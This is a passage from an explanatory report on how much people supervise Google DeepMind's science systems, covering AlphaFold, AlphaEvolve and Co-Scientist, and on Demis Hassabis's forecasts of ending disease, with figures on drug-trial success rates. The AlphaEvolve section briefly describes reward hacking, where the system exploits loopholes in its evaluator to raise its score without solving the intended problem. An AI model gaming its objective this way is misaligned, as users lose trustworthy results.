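# Human supervision in Google DeepMind's science systems and its leaders' forecasts of curing disease

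## Who does what between a scientific question and a medicine

Google DeepMind is the artificial intelligence (AI) research company of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Besides general-purpose models, it builds systems for scientists. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. AlphaEvolve rewrites computer programs over many rounds and keeps the versions that score best on a measure that a person has defined. Co-Scientist is a group of language-model agents that generate, debate and rank ideas about a research goal that a scientist gives them. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company under Alphabet, uses AI to design medicines.

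Demis Hassabis, who runs both companies, has said the end of disease may be within reach in about a decade. He has also said AI cannot yet pose a truly new scientific question. Both statements can be true if AI directed by people is enough to reach that goal. Whether it is enough depends on what work it takes to turn a question into a medicine and who has to do it.

### Seven steps of research

Most research projects contain the same seven pieces of work, though scientists often go back several steps after a failed experiment. Cystic fibrosis is a convenient example because researchers have gone all the way from the cause of the disease to a medicine. The inherited disease ruins a patient's breathing and digestion, Channels TV (2025) reported when three of those researchers won a Lasker Award, a leading American prize in medicine.

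1. Choose the question. For cystic fibrosis this was what goes wrong in patients' cells, and whether a drug could put it right.
2. Propose a hypothesis, a possible answer or explanation that an experiment can test. Geneticists identified the gene behind the disease, CFTR, in 1989. Michael Welsh of the University of Iowa worked out how the protein that it encodes normally behaves and what goes wrong with it in patients. According to the Lasker Foundation, this opened the possibility that small molecules could correct the fault.
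3. Define what counts as success. The CFTR protein lets chloride, one half of table salt, pass through the surface of cells. A researcher can therefore call a compound promising if chloride flows again through cells that have the faulty protein.
4. Search for candidates. Scientists at Vertex Pharmaceuticals used high-throughput screening, in which machines try very large numbers of compounds on cells.
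5. Select what to test. A search turns up more compounds than a company can afford to develop, so chemists and managers pick a few. They also pick the patients to aim for, and here the choice was easier than in many diseases: nearly 90 percent of patients carry the same mutation, as Drug Discovery News' *Lasker-DeBakey 2025 honors breakthroughs that transformed cystic fibrosis* (2025) notes.
6. Run the test, at first on cells and eventually on patients.
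7. Interpret the result. Somebody has to judge whether the evidence bears out the hypothesis, or whether the compound worked for some other reason, or only in the dish.

The same seven steps will serve to compare AlphaFold, AlphaEvolve and Co-Scientist.

Machines took on some of these steps well before the present wave of AI. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that King and his colleagues built in the 2000s to study yeast genes. Adam stored competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robotics and updated the probability of each hypothesis. People had chosen the field of study and built the robot, but Adam did most of the work after that.

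AlphaFold covers far fewer of the steps from question to medicine. As King points out, people generally give a predictive model its problem, training data, input and output formats, and measure of success. The model does not choose which question to ask or design a decisive experiment. AlphaFold is evidently still very useful. King calls AlphaFold 2 the most prominent success of AI prediction in science, and its public database holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

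### Human-in-the-loop and autonomy

A system's autonomy is how many steps of a task it chooses and carries out without a person deciding. In a human-in-the-loop design, a person makes or approves some of the decisions while the system works. Someone who only sets the problem and comes back for the answer is not in the loop in this sense, though choosing the problem may be the most important decision.

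The same software can sit at several points on this range. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025) describes a system called SAGA, in which a planner proposes objectives (quantities to maximize or minimize), an implementer and an optimizer pursue them, and an analyzer reports on the outcome. In "co-pilot" mode, scientists accept or revise both the objectives and the reports in every round. In "semi-pilot" mode, they see only the reports, and their comments guide the planner's next proposal. In "autopilot" mode, all four parts run without human intervention. Of the seven steps, scientists therefore have a say in defining success and interpreting results in co-pilot mode, only in interpreting results in semi-pilot mode, and in neither in autopilot mode.

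Many writers instead grade autonomy on a single scale, and the grades can mislead. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) uses five levels and places Co-Scientist at L2, "Human-Verified, AI-Executed", where the AI does substantial research work and people keep the authority to check and accept it. The paper also puts Aider, a coding tool, at L2, along with The AI Scientist, which goes from an idea through code and analysis to a finished manuscript. These systems do very different amounts of the work, but a person signs off at the end in each case. On the scale in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), level 2 means that the system carries out set stages of the work, while researchers supply the direction and the initial hypothesis. Co-Scientist fits that description poorly, since proposing hypotheses is its main job.

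*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) replaces the scale with a profile of who chooses the scientific objective, who chooses the next experiment, who handles the physical work and its mishaps, and who determines whether the evidence supports the claim. The seven steps follow the same idea but divide the early part more finely, because AlphaEvolve and Co-Scientist do most of their work between the choice of a question and the first laboratory experiment. The paper also counts what people do before and after a run, such as building apparatus, curating data and confirming results by hand, because hours of unattended operation can conceal this labor.

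### From a drug target to an approved medicine

Developing a medicine follows the same steps, but the testing takes many years. It begins with choosing a target, the molecule in the body that the medicine should act on, such as the CFTR protein in cystic fibrosis. Choosing a target means claiming that changing this one molecule will help the patient, so it is part of proposing a hypothesis. Designing a molecule that changes the target in the right way is mostly search and selection. AI can in principle help with either, but Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, found that among small drug companies that use AI, the largest share of programs apply it to designing molecules, typically against a target that biologists already know. IQVIA, Roland's employer, runs clinical trials and sells data to drug makers.

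Preclinical tests come next. Some are in vitro, meaning that researchers test the compound on cells or molecules in the laboratory, and others use animals. A good in vitro result is an early and fairly cheap sign that a compound does something, but most of the development work remains. In the United States, a company must then apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before giving the drug to anyone, and *Exploring regulatory flexibility to create novel incentives to optimize drug discovery* describes the steps that follow. Phase 1 trials look at safety, dose and side effects in a small group of volunteers. Phase 2 trials examine more fully whether the drug works. Phase 3 trials compare it with existing treatments in many more people and for longer, so rare or slow side effects are more likely to appear, as FDA's *Step 3* explains. FDA reviewers then examine all the data and approve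 or reject the drug, and the agency continues to monitor its safety once it is on sale.

Most drugs that enter trials never get that far. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the share of drugs that passed each stage between 2014 and 2023, using records from its subsidiary Citeline. The last column multiplies these shares to show how many of 100 drugs that start Phase 1 would pass each stage.

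| Stage | Main purpose | People who take part | Share that passes | Left of 100 drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Safety and dose | 20–80 | 47% | 47 |
| Phase 2 | Whether the drug works | 100–300 | 28% | 13.2 |
| Phase 3 | Comparison with existing treatments, rarer side effects | 300–3,000 | 55% | 7.2 |
| FDA review | Decision on approval | none | 92% | 6.7 |

Phase 2 is the hardest stage, for a reason that affects what AI can contribute. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that Phase 1 chiefly tests whether the body tolerates a molecule and how the body absorbs and clears it. Phase 2 tests the hypothesis that acting on the molecule's target will help patients. A well-made molecule aimed at the wrong target can pass Phase 1 and still do nothing for patients.

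The overall figure of 6.7 percent is at the low end of the estimates. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, followed 2,092 active ingredients that 18 large companies had in trials between 2006 and 2022, and counted 274 approvals. The average across the companies was 14.3 percent, with AbbVie at 8.1 percent and Amgen at 22.8 percent. Pooling all the ingredients gives 13.1 percent. Part of the gap comes from what each study counts. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) counts 10,954 pairs of a drug and a disease, so a drug that fails in four diseases and succeeds in a fifth counts as four failures and one success. Schuhmacher and colleagues count each ingredient once, as a success if it has at least one approval. They also leave out small biotechnology firms, which Citeline includes.

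The FDA's guide gives the share of drugs that get past Phase 3 as 25 to 30 percent, well below Norstella's 55 percent and the 57 to 60 percent in three older datasets that Schuhmacher and colleagues review. The guide's figure is probably out of date or based on a different way of counting. A reasonable estimate is that between one in fifteen and one in seven drugs that enter Phase 1 are eventually approved.

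Figures for how long each stage takes are patchier, especially for the years before the first trial. AZoLifeSciences' trade guide, *A Guide to Understanding the Drug Discovery Process*, gives three to six years for discovery and roughly one for preclinical tests. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* has firmer data, but on very few cases. Nine start-ups that won approval for a drug took a median of 5.1 years from their first financing to their first Phase 1 trial, 1.7 years from the start of Phase 2 to the start of Phase 3, and 4.2 years from there to approval. The time to the first Phase 1 trial varied greatly, and some firms had begun Phase 1 before they raised any money. These companies all succeeded, so they may well have been quicker than most.

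Clinical development as a whole took 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, according to *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an Applied Clinical Trials article by Brian O'Dwyer, an IQVIA executive. At the 2025 pace, a drug that entered its first trial in 2026 would finish in 2036. Schuhmacher and colleagues give a similar eight to ten years from the first trial in people to approval, and an average of 14 years from the first idea to launch. FDA review accounts for little of this time. The median review took 9.9 months in the latest period, ending in 2022, covered by *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*.

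Much of the rest is waiting. Enrolling patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, and the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that the gaps between one trial and the next had grown by three months. O'Dwyer concludes that the way companies run their trials now holds them back more than scientific capability does. His employer sells trial services, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but the enrollment and gap figures are consistent with it. All of this delay falls in the step of running the test. A better hypothesis or molecule does not shorten it directly, although it could mean fewer failed trials.

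### Treating, curing and preventing

A regulator approves a drug for sale if it works well enough and is safe enough, whether or not it cures anything. Cleveland Clinic's *Cure* defines a cure as the disease going away for good, unlike remission, in which it may come back. The standards body CDISC's formal definition for clinical data, which CISMeF's *Cure* reproduces, similarly requires that the disease is eliminated and does not recur. The National Cancer Institute's *curative therapy* entry defines curative therapy by its goal of full recovery, which a given patient may not reach.

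Cystic fibrosis shows how far a treatment can go without meeting that standard. The FDA approved the three-drug combination Trikafta in 2019, thirty years after geneticists identified the cystic fibrosis gene. Trikafta belongs to a class of drugs that nearly completely reverse the signs and symptoms of the disease and slow its progress (Singer and Budinger, 2025). Lius (2025), in *Triple-Drug Combination for Cystic Fibrosis Wins Lasker Award*, calls the disease manageable. But patients still carry the mutation and have to keep taking the drugs. Forecasting treatments this good for every disease is an enormous claim, though a smaller one than forecasting a cure for every disease.

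Prevention keeps people from falling ill and generally does nothing for those who are already ill. WikiDoc's *Cure* gives the example of the polio vaccine, which protects infants but does not help a patient who has polio. Proving that prevention works is also slow, because most healthy volunteers in a trial would not have developed the disease anyway. Researchers have to enroll many of them and wait until enough people in the comparison group fall ill. For a disease that develops over decades, that wait alone can take longer than the usual trials of a treatment.

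## What Google DeepMind's leaders have forecast about disease and said about AI's limits

The forecasts about disease come mostly from Hassabis, in interviews, talks and short posts, and he made most of them while he was Google DeepMind's chief executive. Nolan (2026) reported that he gave up that job on August 5, 2026 to become the company's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily management. Hassabis still leads Isomorphic Labs, according to Gizmodo, so he has a financial interest in optimism about medicine. Isomorphic raised $600 million in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Solve All Disease?*.

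Headlines have often made his forecasts sound firmer than they were in his own words.

### The interview of April 2025

The best-known forecast comes from Scott Pelley's interview with Hassabis for the CBS television news program *60 Minutes*. Hassabis said that designing one drug takes on average ten years and billions of dollars, and that AI could maybe cut the years to months or even weeks. CBS News paraphrased his forecast about disease in *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, writing that he believes the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade.

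The phrase "end of disease" seems to have come from the interview question. ETV Bharat's *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years* reports that Hassabis was asked whether AI could lead to the end of all diseases and replied that this was attainable, perhaps within the next decade or so. In an April 22 post on X about the interview, he wrote that AI could "perhaps one day even solve all disease", without giving a date. Analytics India Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO says AI could end all diseases* had him predicting that AI would eventually help eliminate all diseases within the next decade. He did accept a timeframe in the interview, but more loosely than that article or ETV Bharat's headline suggests.

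Hassabis's remark about drug design compares the times for two different processes. The ten years and billions of dollars cover the whole path to an approved medicine. He used the ten-year figure the same way in January 2026, counting from understanding a target to having a drug ready for the market. The months or weeks can only refer to finding and designing a molecule, because trials in people take far longer.

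In a June 2026 interview with Roberto Nickson, *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything (Google DeepMind CEO Interview)*, Demis Hassabis said that searching for a molecule takes all the time and much of the cost, and that researchers must still validate the result in the laboratory and in clinical trials. According to industry figures, however, clinical development takes longer than discovery and preclinical tests together. Nickson raised the same problem in his commentary, saying that if the search shrinks to weeks and validation still takes ten years, a cure is still ten years away.

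### Questions that AI cannot yet ask

In the same *60 Minutes* interview, Hassabis said that current systems lack imagination. He compared them to an average of all the human knowledge they have learned from, and said they cannot yet come up with a question, conjecture or hypothesis that nobody has thought of. CBS printed a garbled version of this last point, in which AI cannot "go beyond asking" a new question, but the rest of the passage makes his meaning clear.

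Analytics India Magazine reported that he thought that in five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, AI systems might be able to generate important scientific problems and conjectures as well as solve them. His ten-year forecast for curing disease also runs to 2035, so on this timetable AI would gain the ability in the second half of that period.

The fullest account of the limit is in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation in the Winter/Spring 2026 issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The interview was friendly, as James Manyika is a senior Google executive. Hassabis called asking the right question the hardest part of science, and said that nobody fully understands how human experts do it and that AI systems certainly cannot do it yet. He also complained that the systems are inconsistent, because they solve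 Math Olympiad problems and then fail at elementary math when someone rephrases a question.

Hassabis said that a system that solves a hard problem is useful and impressive, but that coming up with a conjecture as meaningful as the Riemann hypothesis is much more difficult. The hypothesis is a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have found a proof of it with the company's AI model Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*. If the proof is right, AI will have helped answer a question that a person posed in 1859, but the proof would not refute Hassabis's remark about the difficulty of posing such questions.

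He says this even though his company promotes Co-Scientist, whose main job is proposing hypotheses. The likely explanation is that he sets a high bar for novelty. In a talk at Stanford University, he said that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at the board game Go, had come up with a novel idea when it found strategies that human players had missed. But he said there are higher levels of creativity, and he has proposed tests for them, such as whether an AI trained only on knowledge up to 1910 could arrive at general relativity. A hypothesis can be worth testing in a laboratory without meeting that standard. When he described Gemini for Science, a package that includes Co-Scientist, to Nickson, he talked about citations, looking up literature and reading graphs.

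In *Daedalus* he also said that for the next decade or so, scientists should think of AI as a tool for number crunching, pattern matching and low-level coding or engineering. He expected conjectures and hypotheses to come from human experts, whom the tools would make maybe ten or a hundred times more efficient. He was unsure what would happen after that, but said the systems might become more like collaborators.

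This is his clearest statement that people will keep choosing the ideas during roughly the years when he thinks ending disease may be possible. But he did not say how he would measure efficiency, and a faster scientist does not produce a medicine proportionally faster. Suppose that discovery and preclinical work take four to seven years, and that AI speeds up all of it. A tenfold gain would cut this to between five and eight months, and a hundredfold gain to less than a month. The larger gain would therefore save only four to eight more months per drug, and about ten years of clinical development would follow in either case. AI could still help more than this estimate suggests, because faster scientists could pursue more drugs at once.

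### A looser forecast for disease in 2026

Hassabis's later statements about disease are mostly less definite than the one from April 2025. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked for his boldest prediction about how AI would change the world. He answered that, "done right", there would be a new golden era of discovery in 10 to 15 years, with human health revolutionized and personalized medicine a reality. His answer in Fortune's transcript, *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), does not mention cures. A news article about the same interview, *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026), added "curing major diseases" to the prediction. Fortune lightly edited the transcript and may have cut the phrase, but it is more likely Lichtenberg's summary.

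Hassabis had set the same condition in mid-2025, when he told Wired that "if everything goes well" there should be an era of radical abundance driven by AGI, Fortune (2025) reported. In *Daedalus* he listed curing diseases, especially those that most burden poorer parts of the world, as the first benefit he hoped for, but gave no date.

The Stanford talk took place in the week of Google's annual developer conference in May 2026, and McDowell (2026) published the transcript on June 18. Hassabis said there that the company was trying to solve all disease, and he argued that the AI industry owes the public more evidence of benefits. He said that there should be 20 AlphaFolds and that the industry has to stop talking hypothetically about curing cancer and "actually cure cancer". He was making a demand of his own field, and it is hard to read it as a forecast. He also criticized some of his peers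 for sounding far too certain when the situation is hugely uncertain.

His statements from the autumn follow the same pattern. In October 2026 a Wall Street Journal reporter asked him whether curing cancer was possible. He saw no insurmountable obstacles at present, only "hard things, but not impossible things", according to Mint's reprint of the profile, *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. He said Isomorphic was not just trying to solve one disease, but aimed to build many models and a whole process that could revolutionize drug discovery. When Isomorphic announced its $5 billion in November, he wrote on X that the money would accelerate its mission to "Solve All Disease", NDTV Profit reported. In the company's press release (Isomorphic Labs, 2026), he spoke more modestly of driving its first programs toward clinical trials.

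In the same release, Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, made a bolder claim about the company's current work. He said its teams were routinely solving biological problems that had stalled traditional research for decades, and that its advances translated directly into better molecules that could become medicines. He named no disease and gave no date, and a statement accompanying a funding round is weak evidence until the company publishes the results behind it.

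### The date for AGI moved closer

Over the same months Hassabis became more definite about AGI. In April 2025 he expected it in five to ten years. He gave the same range in December, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. At Stanford in May 2026, he estimated 2030, plus or minus a year. In his August message about his new job he wrote that AGI felt "close at hand". In October he told the Wall Street Journal that he expected it within two to three years, or late 2028 to late 2029, and that he was "updating nearer and nearer".

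After the May conference, he acknowledged choosing some of his language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously, Tom's Guide reported. His dates may therefore lean early. Still, he has moved them in the same direction several times and has cited what he sees in AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, as part of the reason.

Hassabis's new dates for AGI conflict with what he said in *Daedalus*, where he expected hypotheses to come from human experts for a decade. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and he said in the same conversation that any candidate should be able to come up with a useful new hypothesis. If such a system exists by late 2029, AI will be able to propose hypotheses about six years before that decade ends. The conflict was smaller when he expected AGI between 2030 and 2035.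 He may have changed his mind since the *Daedalus* conversation, or he may think scientists will keep choosing the hypotheses even when AI could. Otherwise one of the two forecasts must be wrong.

His disease forecast did not move in the same way. If he thought AGI would be the main cause of the end of disease, his date for ending disease would probably have moved closer when his date for AGI did. Since April 2025, his statements about disease have either had no date or, in the Davos interview, a later and vaguer one. He might think that trials and biology determine how quickly diseases can be cured, whatever AI can do, which would be reasonable. Or the original "decade or so" may have been an offhand reply not based on his expectations about AI.

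### All disease, cure and the start of the decade

The table sets out the main statements in order. A dash means that the statement gives no date for AGI.

| Date | Source | What Hassabis said about disease | When | When he expected AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | CBS News, ETV Bharat | Agreed that the end of disease was attainable | Next decade or so | 5–10 years |
| April 22, 2025 | ETV Bharat (his post on X) | AI could perhaps solve all disease | "One day" | – |
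| January 2026 | Fortune | Human health revolutionized | 10–15 years | – |
| Winter/Spring 2026 | Hassabis and Manyika | Curing diseases is the first benefit he hopes for | No date | – |
| May 2026 | McDowell | Trying to solve all disease; the field should actually cure cancer | No date | 2030, plus or minus a year |
| October 2026 | Mint | Curing cancer is hard but not impossible | No date | 2–3 years |
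| November 2026 | NDTV Profit | Isomorphic's mission is to solve all disease | No date | – |

Hassabis says "all disease" when he describes a mission, but when he describes what AI has to achieve, he tends to name cancer, or diseases in general. He rarely says "most" or "many" diseases, which would be easier to defend. Other people have widened the claim. Nickson introduced him as believing that AI could help cure every disease on Earth within a decade, including diseases that nobody has discovered yet. Nickson later repeated the ten-year claim in a question about whether commercial AI was hampering that mission. Hassabis answered the part about commerce and neither confirmed nor corrected the rest.

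Hassabis generally talks about "solving" disease rather than "curing" it. Even Trikafta, the cystic fibrosis drug, falls short of a cure. When Fortune's interviewer pointed out his preference for "solve" at Davos, he explained how drug discovery works but not how the two words differ. He calls protein structure prediction solved, and in *Daedalus* he explained that AlphaFold's answers are maybe not perfect but close enough for practical purposes. By analogy, solving disease could mean having a dependable method for finding good medicines, which fits his description of Isomorphic as building a process. Many patients would take "solving disease" to mean something much stronger.

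"Within reach" is even vaguer. It could mean that nobody will be ill by the end of the decade, or that researchers will by then know how to end disease but still have years of trials ahead.

The fairest deadline for Hassabis's forecast is April 2035, with some slack for "or so", because he agreed to a decade in the *60 Minutes* interview in April 2025. Journalists have tended to restart the count, which would keep moving the deadline back. Nickson asked in mid-2026 about curing all disease in the next ten years, which would mean 2036, and in November 2026 the Hindustan Times article described Hassabis as having suggested that AI could help solve all diseases within a decade, without giving a starting point. The 10 to 15 years from Davos run to between 2036 and 2041, but they apply to a golden era of discovery and a revolution in health, which is a smaller claim than the end of disease.

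### What would count as the forecast failing

On the strictest reading, the forecast is that every disease will have a cure by April 2035, so a single common disease without one would prove it wrong. Read this way, the forecast is already very hard to believe. At the 2025 pace of clinical development, a drug that reaches patients by then would have had to start its first trial by about the time of the interview. Either the drugs needed to cure every disease were already in trials, or trials must become much shorter. Isomorphic had not tested any medicine in people by November 2026, according to the Hindustan Times article.

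A more generous test would require a treatment as good as Trikafta for every major disease. The forecast would then fail if in 2035 most people with Alzheimer's disease, for example, still had no drug that nearly stops it. Observers could check this without much argument if they agreed beforehand on a list of major diseases.

The loosest reading, that researchers will have a dependable way to find cures, is the hardest to test because the cures could come later. Phase 2 trials, where most drugs fail, are a reasonable test. If AI had made disease solvable in this sense, drugs found with it should pass far more often. A pass rate still near the recent 28 percent in 2035 would be strong evidence against the forecast. But almost no result would contradict Hassabis's statement that he sees no insurmountable obstacles to curing cancer.

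Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, has made a forecast that is much easier to check. He told the Financial Times that within a decade AI could cut the average time to develop a drug from 12 years to about eight, and that he hoped it could raise the share of drugs entering human trials that win approval from 8 to 12 percent, the Hindustan Times article reported. Estimates of the approval rate depend on how researchers count, so a fair check would need to use the same method before and after. Narasimhan sits on Anthropic's board and Novartis is a partner of Isomorphic, so he has reasons to be hopeful about AI. Even if the approval rate rose to 12 percent, 88 of every 100 drugs that entered trials would still fail.

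## How AlphaFold and AlphaEvolve depend on targets that people set

In his conversation with Manyika in *Daedalus*, Hassabis gave three criteria for problems that suit today's AI techniques. The problem must come down to a space of possible combinations too large for a computer to try every one. There must be enough data to learn what that space looks like, or a simulator that can produce more, and ideally both. And there must be a clear objective to maximize or minimize.

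The board game Go meets these criteria almost by nature. It has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, a computer can play against itself to produce more games, and the rules determine the winner. Scientific problems don't come with such rules, so people have to notice that a question can be restated as a search, collect the data or write the simulator, and decide what to measure. Hassabis also said that his company looks for problems whose solution would open up whole new branches of research, a quality that no formula measures.

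People set the objectives for both AlphaFold and AlphaEvolve, but at different times. DeepMind's researchers set AlphaFold's objective once, when they trained it, while each AlphaEvolve user writes a new one. Software could in principle make some of these choices, as SAGA's planner does when it proposes its own objectives.

### From a string of letters to a protein's shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, or residue. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Hassabis estimates that an average protein could take roughly 10³⁰⁰ shapes. Trying them one by one would take longer than the age of the universe. For fifty years, researchers had looked for a way to predict the right shape from the letters alone.

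*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the version that biologists call AlphaFold 2. A user gives the program the amino acid sequence of one protein. It searches databases for related sequences, mostly versions of the same protein in other species, and aligns them. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* explains that the alignment shows which amino acids evolve together. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often survives only if the other changes to fit it. Amino acids that vary together are therefore probably close to each other in the folded protein, even when they are far apart in the chain.

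The Evoformer, one part of the neural network, works on two tables at once, one holding the alignment and the other an entry for every pair of residues. A second part, the structure module, uses the result to place the residues in space. According to *Mathematical and Computational Models of Biochemical Reactions and Cell Signaling*, the output is a set of coordinates for all the protein's heavy atoms (every atom except hydrogen). AlphaFold then feeds its output back in and repeats the calculation three times to refine the prediction.

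AlphaFold gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100. A user might trust a protein's high-scoring core and ignore a low-scoring tail, which often has no fixed shape. The score is the network's own estimate of its accuracy, so a high score is a good reason to rely on a structure but does not replace a measurement.

AlphaFold's network learned from about 150,000 known structures. Structural biologists had worked them out over thirty to forty years with very expensive equipment such as electron microscopes, and Hassabis said this was "just about enough data". During training, the network predicted structures that biologists had already measured, and the training software adjusted it to reduce the difference between its predictions and the measurements. Its objective was therefore to match what people had found in the laboratory. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, also traces AlphaFold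 to decades of experimental work and to statistical methods that other researchers gradually developed. DeepMind's neural network was a huge advance, but it could not have learned much without those known structures.

Biologists also supplied the test, the Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP), which they have run since 1994. Teams receive the sequences of proteins whose structures nobody has published and predict the structures while other groups measure them. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measurements. Because the test is blind, a model cannot do well by memorizing the answers. Predictions improved slowly from the mid-1990s to 2016, and remained poor for difficult proteins, until deep learning brought large gains in 2018 and especially in 2020.

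In the 2020 round, AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 and the second-placed team 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. The score adds up how far a team was above or below the average for each protein. AlphaFold led by a very wide margin, but its structures were not necessarily more than two and a half times as accurate. Hassabis described them as accurate to the level of atoms, which experimenters need for a prediction to be useful.

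The result let DeepMind predict structures that laboratories had not determined. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* that decades of experiments had covered only 17 percent of the residues in human proteins. They ran AlphaFold on almost all of those proteins. DeepMind then spent about a year predicting the 200 million structures in its public database, roughly 1,300 for every structure in the original training archive. Nobody has measured the structures of most of these proteins, so AlphaFold's confidence score is the main guide to whether those predictions are right.

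### What a protein's shape does not reveal about disease

AlphaFold 2 produces what Hassabis calls a static snapshot of one protein. But proteins move, change shape and act on other molecules, and medicines work by interfering with that activity. Hassabis says AlphaFold 3 predicts how a protein fits together with another protein, DNA, RNA or a ligand (a molecule that attaches to a protein, as many drugs do). These predictions are much closer to what a drug designer needs, and Isomorphic Labs is building further models for drug design.

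Processes in a cell usually involve more than two molecules, with one interaction setting off the next. Hassabis said that modeling a whole cell would require doing "much better than that". He expects the next stages to be a single pathway, then perhaps a simple cell such as yeast. For more than twenty years he has wanted a simulated cell in which researchers could explore ideas much faster than in a laboratory, then confirm them there. By his own criteria, this would be a simulator for problems that now lack one.

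Even with AlphaFold and the sequence of every human protein, biologists in 1980 could not have identified CFTR as the protein behind cystic fibrosis from its predicted structure. They could have predicted its shape along with thousands of others, but geneticists would still have had to find the link to the disease by studying inheritance. The structure would have been most useful later, when chemists were looking for a compound that corrects the protein's fault.

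A structure can also help earlier, because it gives clues to what an unfamiliar protein does. Hassabis says a protein's shape is really important for understanding disease as well as for finding drugs. AlphaFold predicts structures extremely well, but somebody still has to connect the protein to an illness and argue that changing it will help the patient. A more accurate structure does not show whether that argument is right.

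### How AlphaEvolve improves a program

AlphaEvolve can work on many more questions than AlphaFold because its users write the objective themselves. In the main diagram of *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the human defines "What?" and the system figures out "How?". A user supplies a problem statement, an initial program and an evaluator. The problem statement is in ordinary language and can include equations, advice or relevant papers. The initial program has to run but can be very crude. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians who use the system, describes it as typically a naive solution. The evaluator is code that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores.

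The user marks the parts of the code that AlphaEvolve may rewrite. The evaluator stays outside those parts, so the system cannot raise its score by changing the scoring rules. It can still exploit a loophole in the rules to raise its score without solving the intended problem. This is called reward hacking, and users have to guard against it.

Once the user starts a run, AlphaEvolve repeats the following cycle:

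1. It draws one program from a database of earlier attempts to improve, and a few others to serve as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, together with the user's instructions.
3. A language model writes a change to the code. The change usually consists of passages to remove and new passages to put in their place.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the change and runs the evaluator on the new program.
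5. It stores the program with its score, and later rounds build mostly on the programs that did well.

AlphaEvolve keeps a varied population of programs, because always choosing the best one would soon lead to many near-copies of it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a selection process that considers traits such as a program's length and complexity as well as its score. A short, unusual program can therefore survive long enough to lead to a better one.

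In 2025 AlphaEvolve used two versions of Google's Gemini 2.0, a fast one that proposed many changes and a stronger one that occasionally proposed better ones. FunSearch, the company's earlier system of this kind, used millions of model outputs for a problem, while AlphaEvolve could work with thousands. This makes a slow evaluator practical, and Novikov and colleagues considered about 100 hours of computing per candidate feasible. Users can also set a series of increasingly difficult tests, so that a weak program fails early and uses little computing time.

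This cycle is AlphaEvolve's inner loop. In the outer loop, people set the problem, look at the results, and perhaps change the evaluator and start again. AlphaEvolve is quite autonomous within a run, since nobody has to approve its changes, but it cannot tell if the score measures the wrong thing.

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve's design one at a time to test how much each contributes. On two problems, matrix multiplication and the kissing number described below, performance fell when they took out the background information that people had put in the prompt. It also fell when they gave the model the same initial program every time instead of letting it build on earlier successes. They averaged only three runs per problem, but the drop was large enough that they called every component's contribution significant.

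Google now sells AlphaEvolve to other organizations, which also set its targets. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* instructs customers to supply working code and their own evaluation metrics.

### A worked example with touching spheres

The kissing number is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions the number is six, as Quanta Magazine (2025) illustrates with six pennies that fit exactly around a seventh. In three dimensions, Isaac Newton thought the answer was 12 and the astronomer David Gregory suspected 13 when they discussed it in 1694. Mathematicians proved Newton right in 1953.

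Mathematicians can ask the same question in any number of dimensions by giving each point one coordinate per dimension. They know the exact answer only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24, according to *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026). In other dimensions they have a lower bound, from the best arrangement anyone has found, and an upper bound, from a proof that no arrangement can exceed it. AlphaEvolve worked on the lower bound in dimension 11.

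A person has to turn the question into something that a computer can score. If two outer spheres touch each other and the central sphere, the three centers form an equilateral triangle, so the outer spheres are 60 degrees apart as seen from the middle. An arrangement is valid if every pair of outer spheres is at least 60 degrees apart.

Novikov and colleagues used a check that needs no angles. The candidate is a list of points around the origin, which is the center of the central sphere. The list passes if the smallest distance between any two points is at least as large as the greatest distance from any point to the origin:

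min ‖x − y‖ ≥ max ‖x‖

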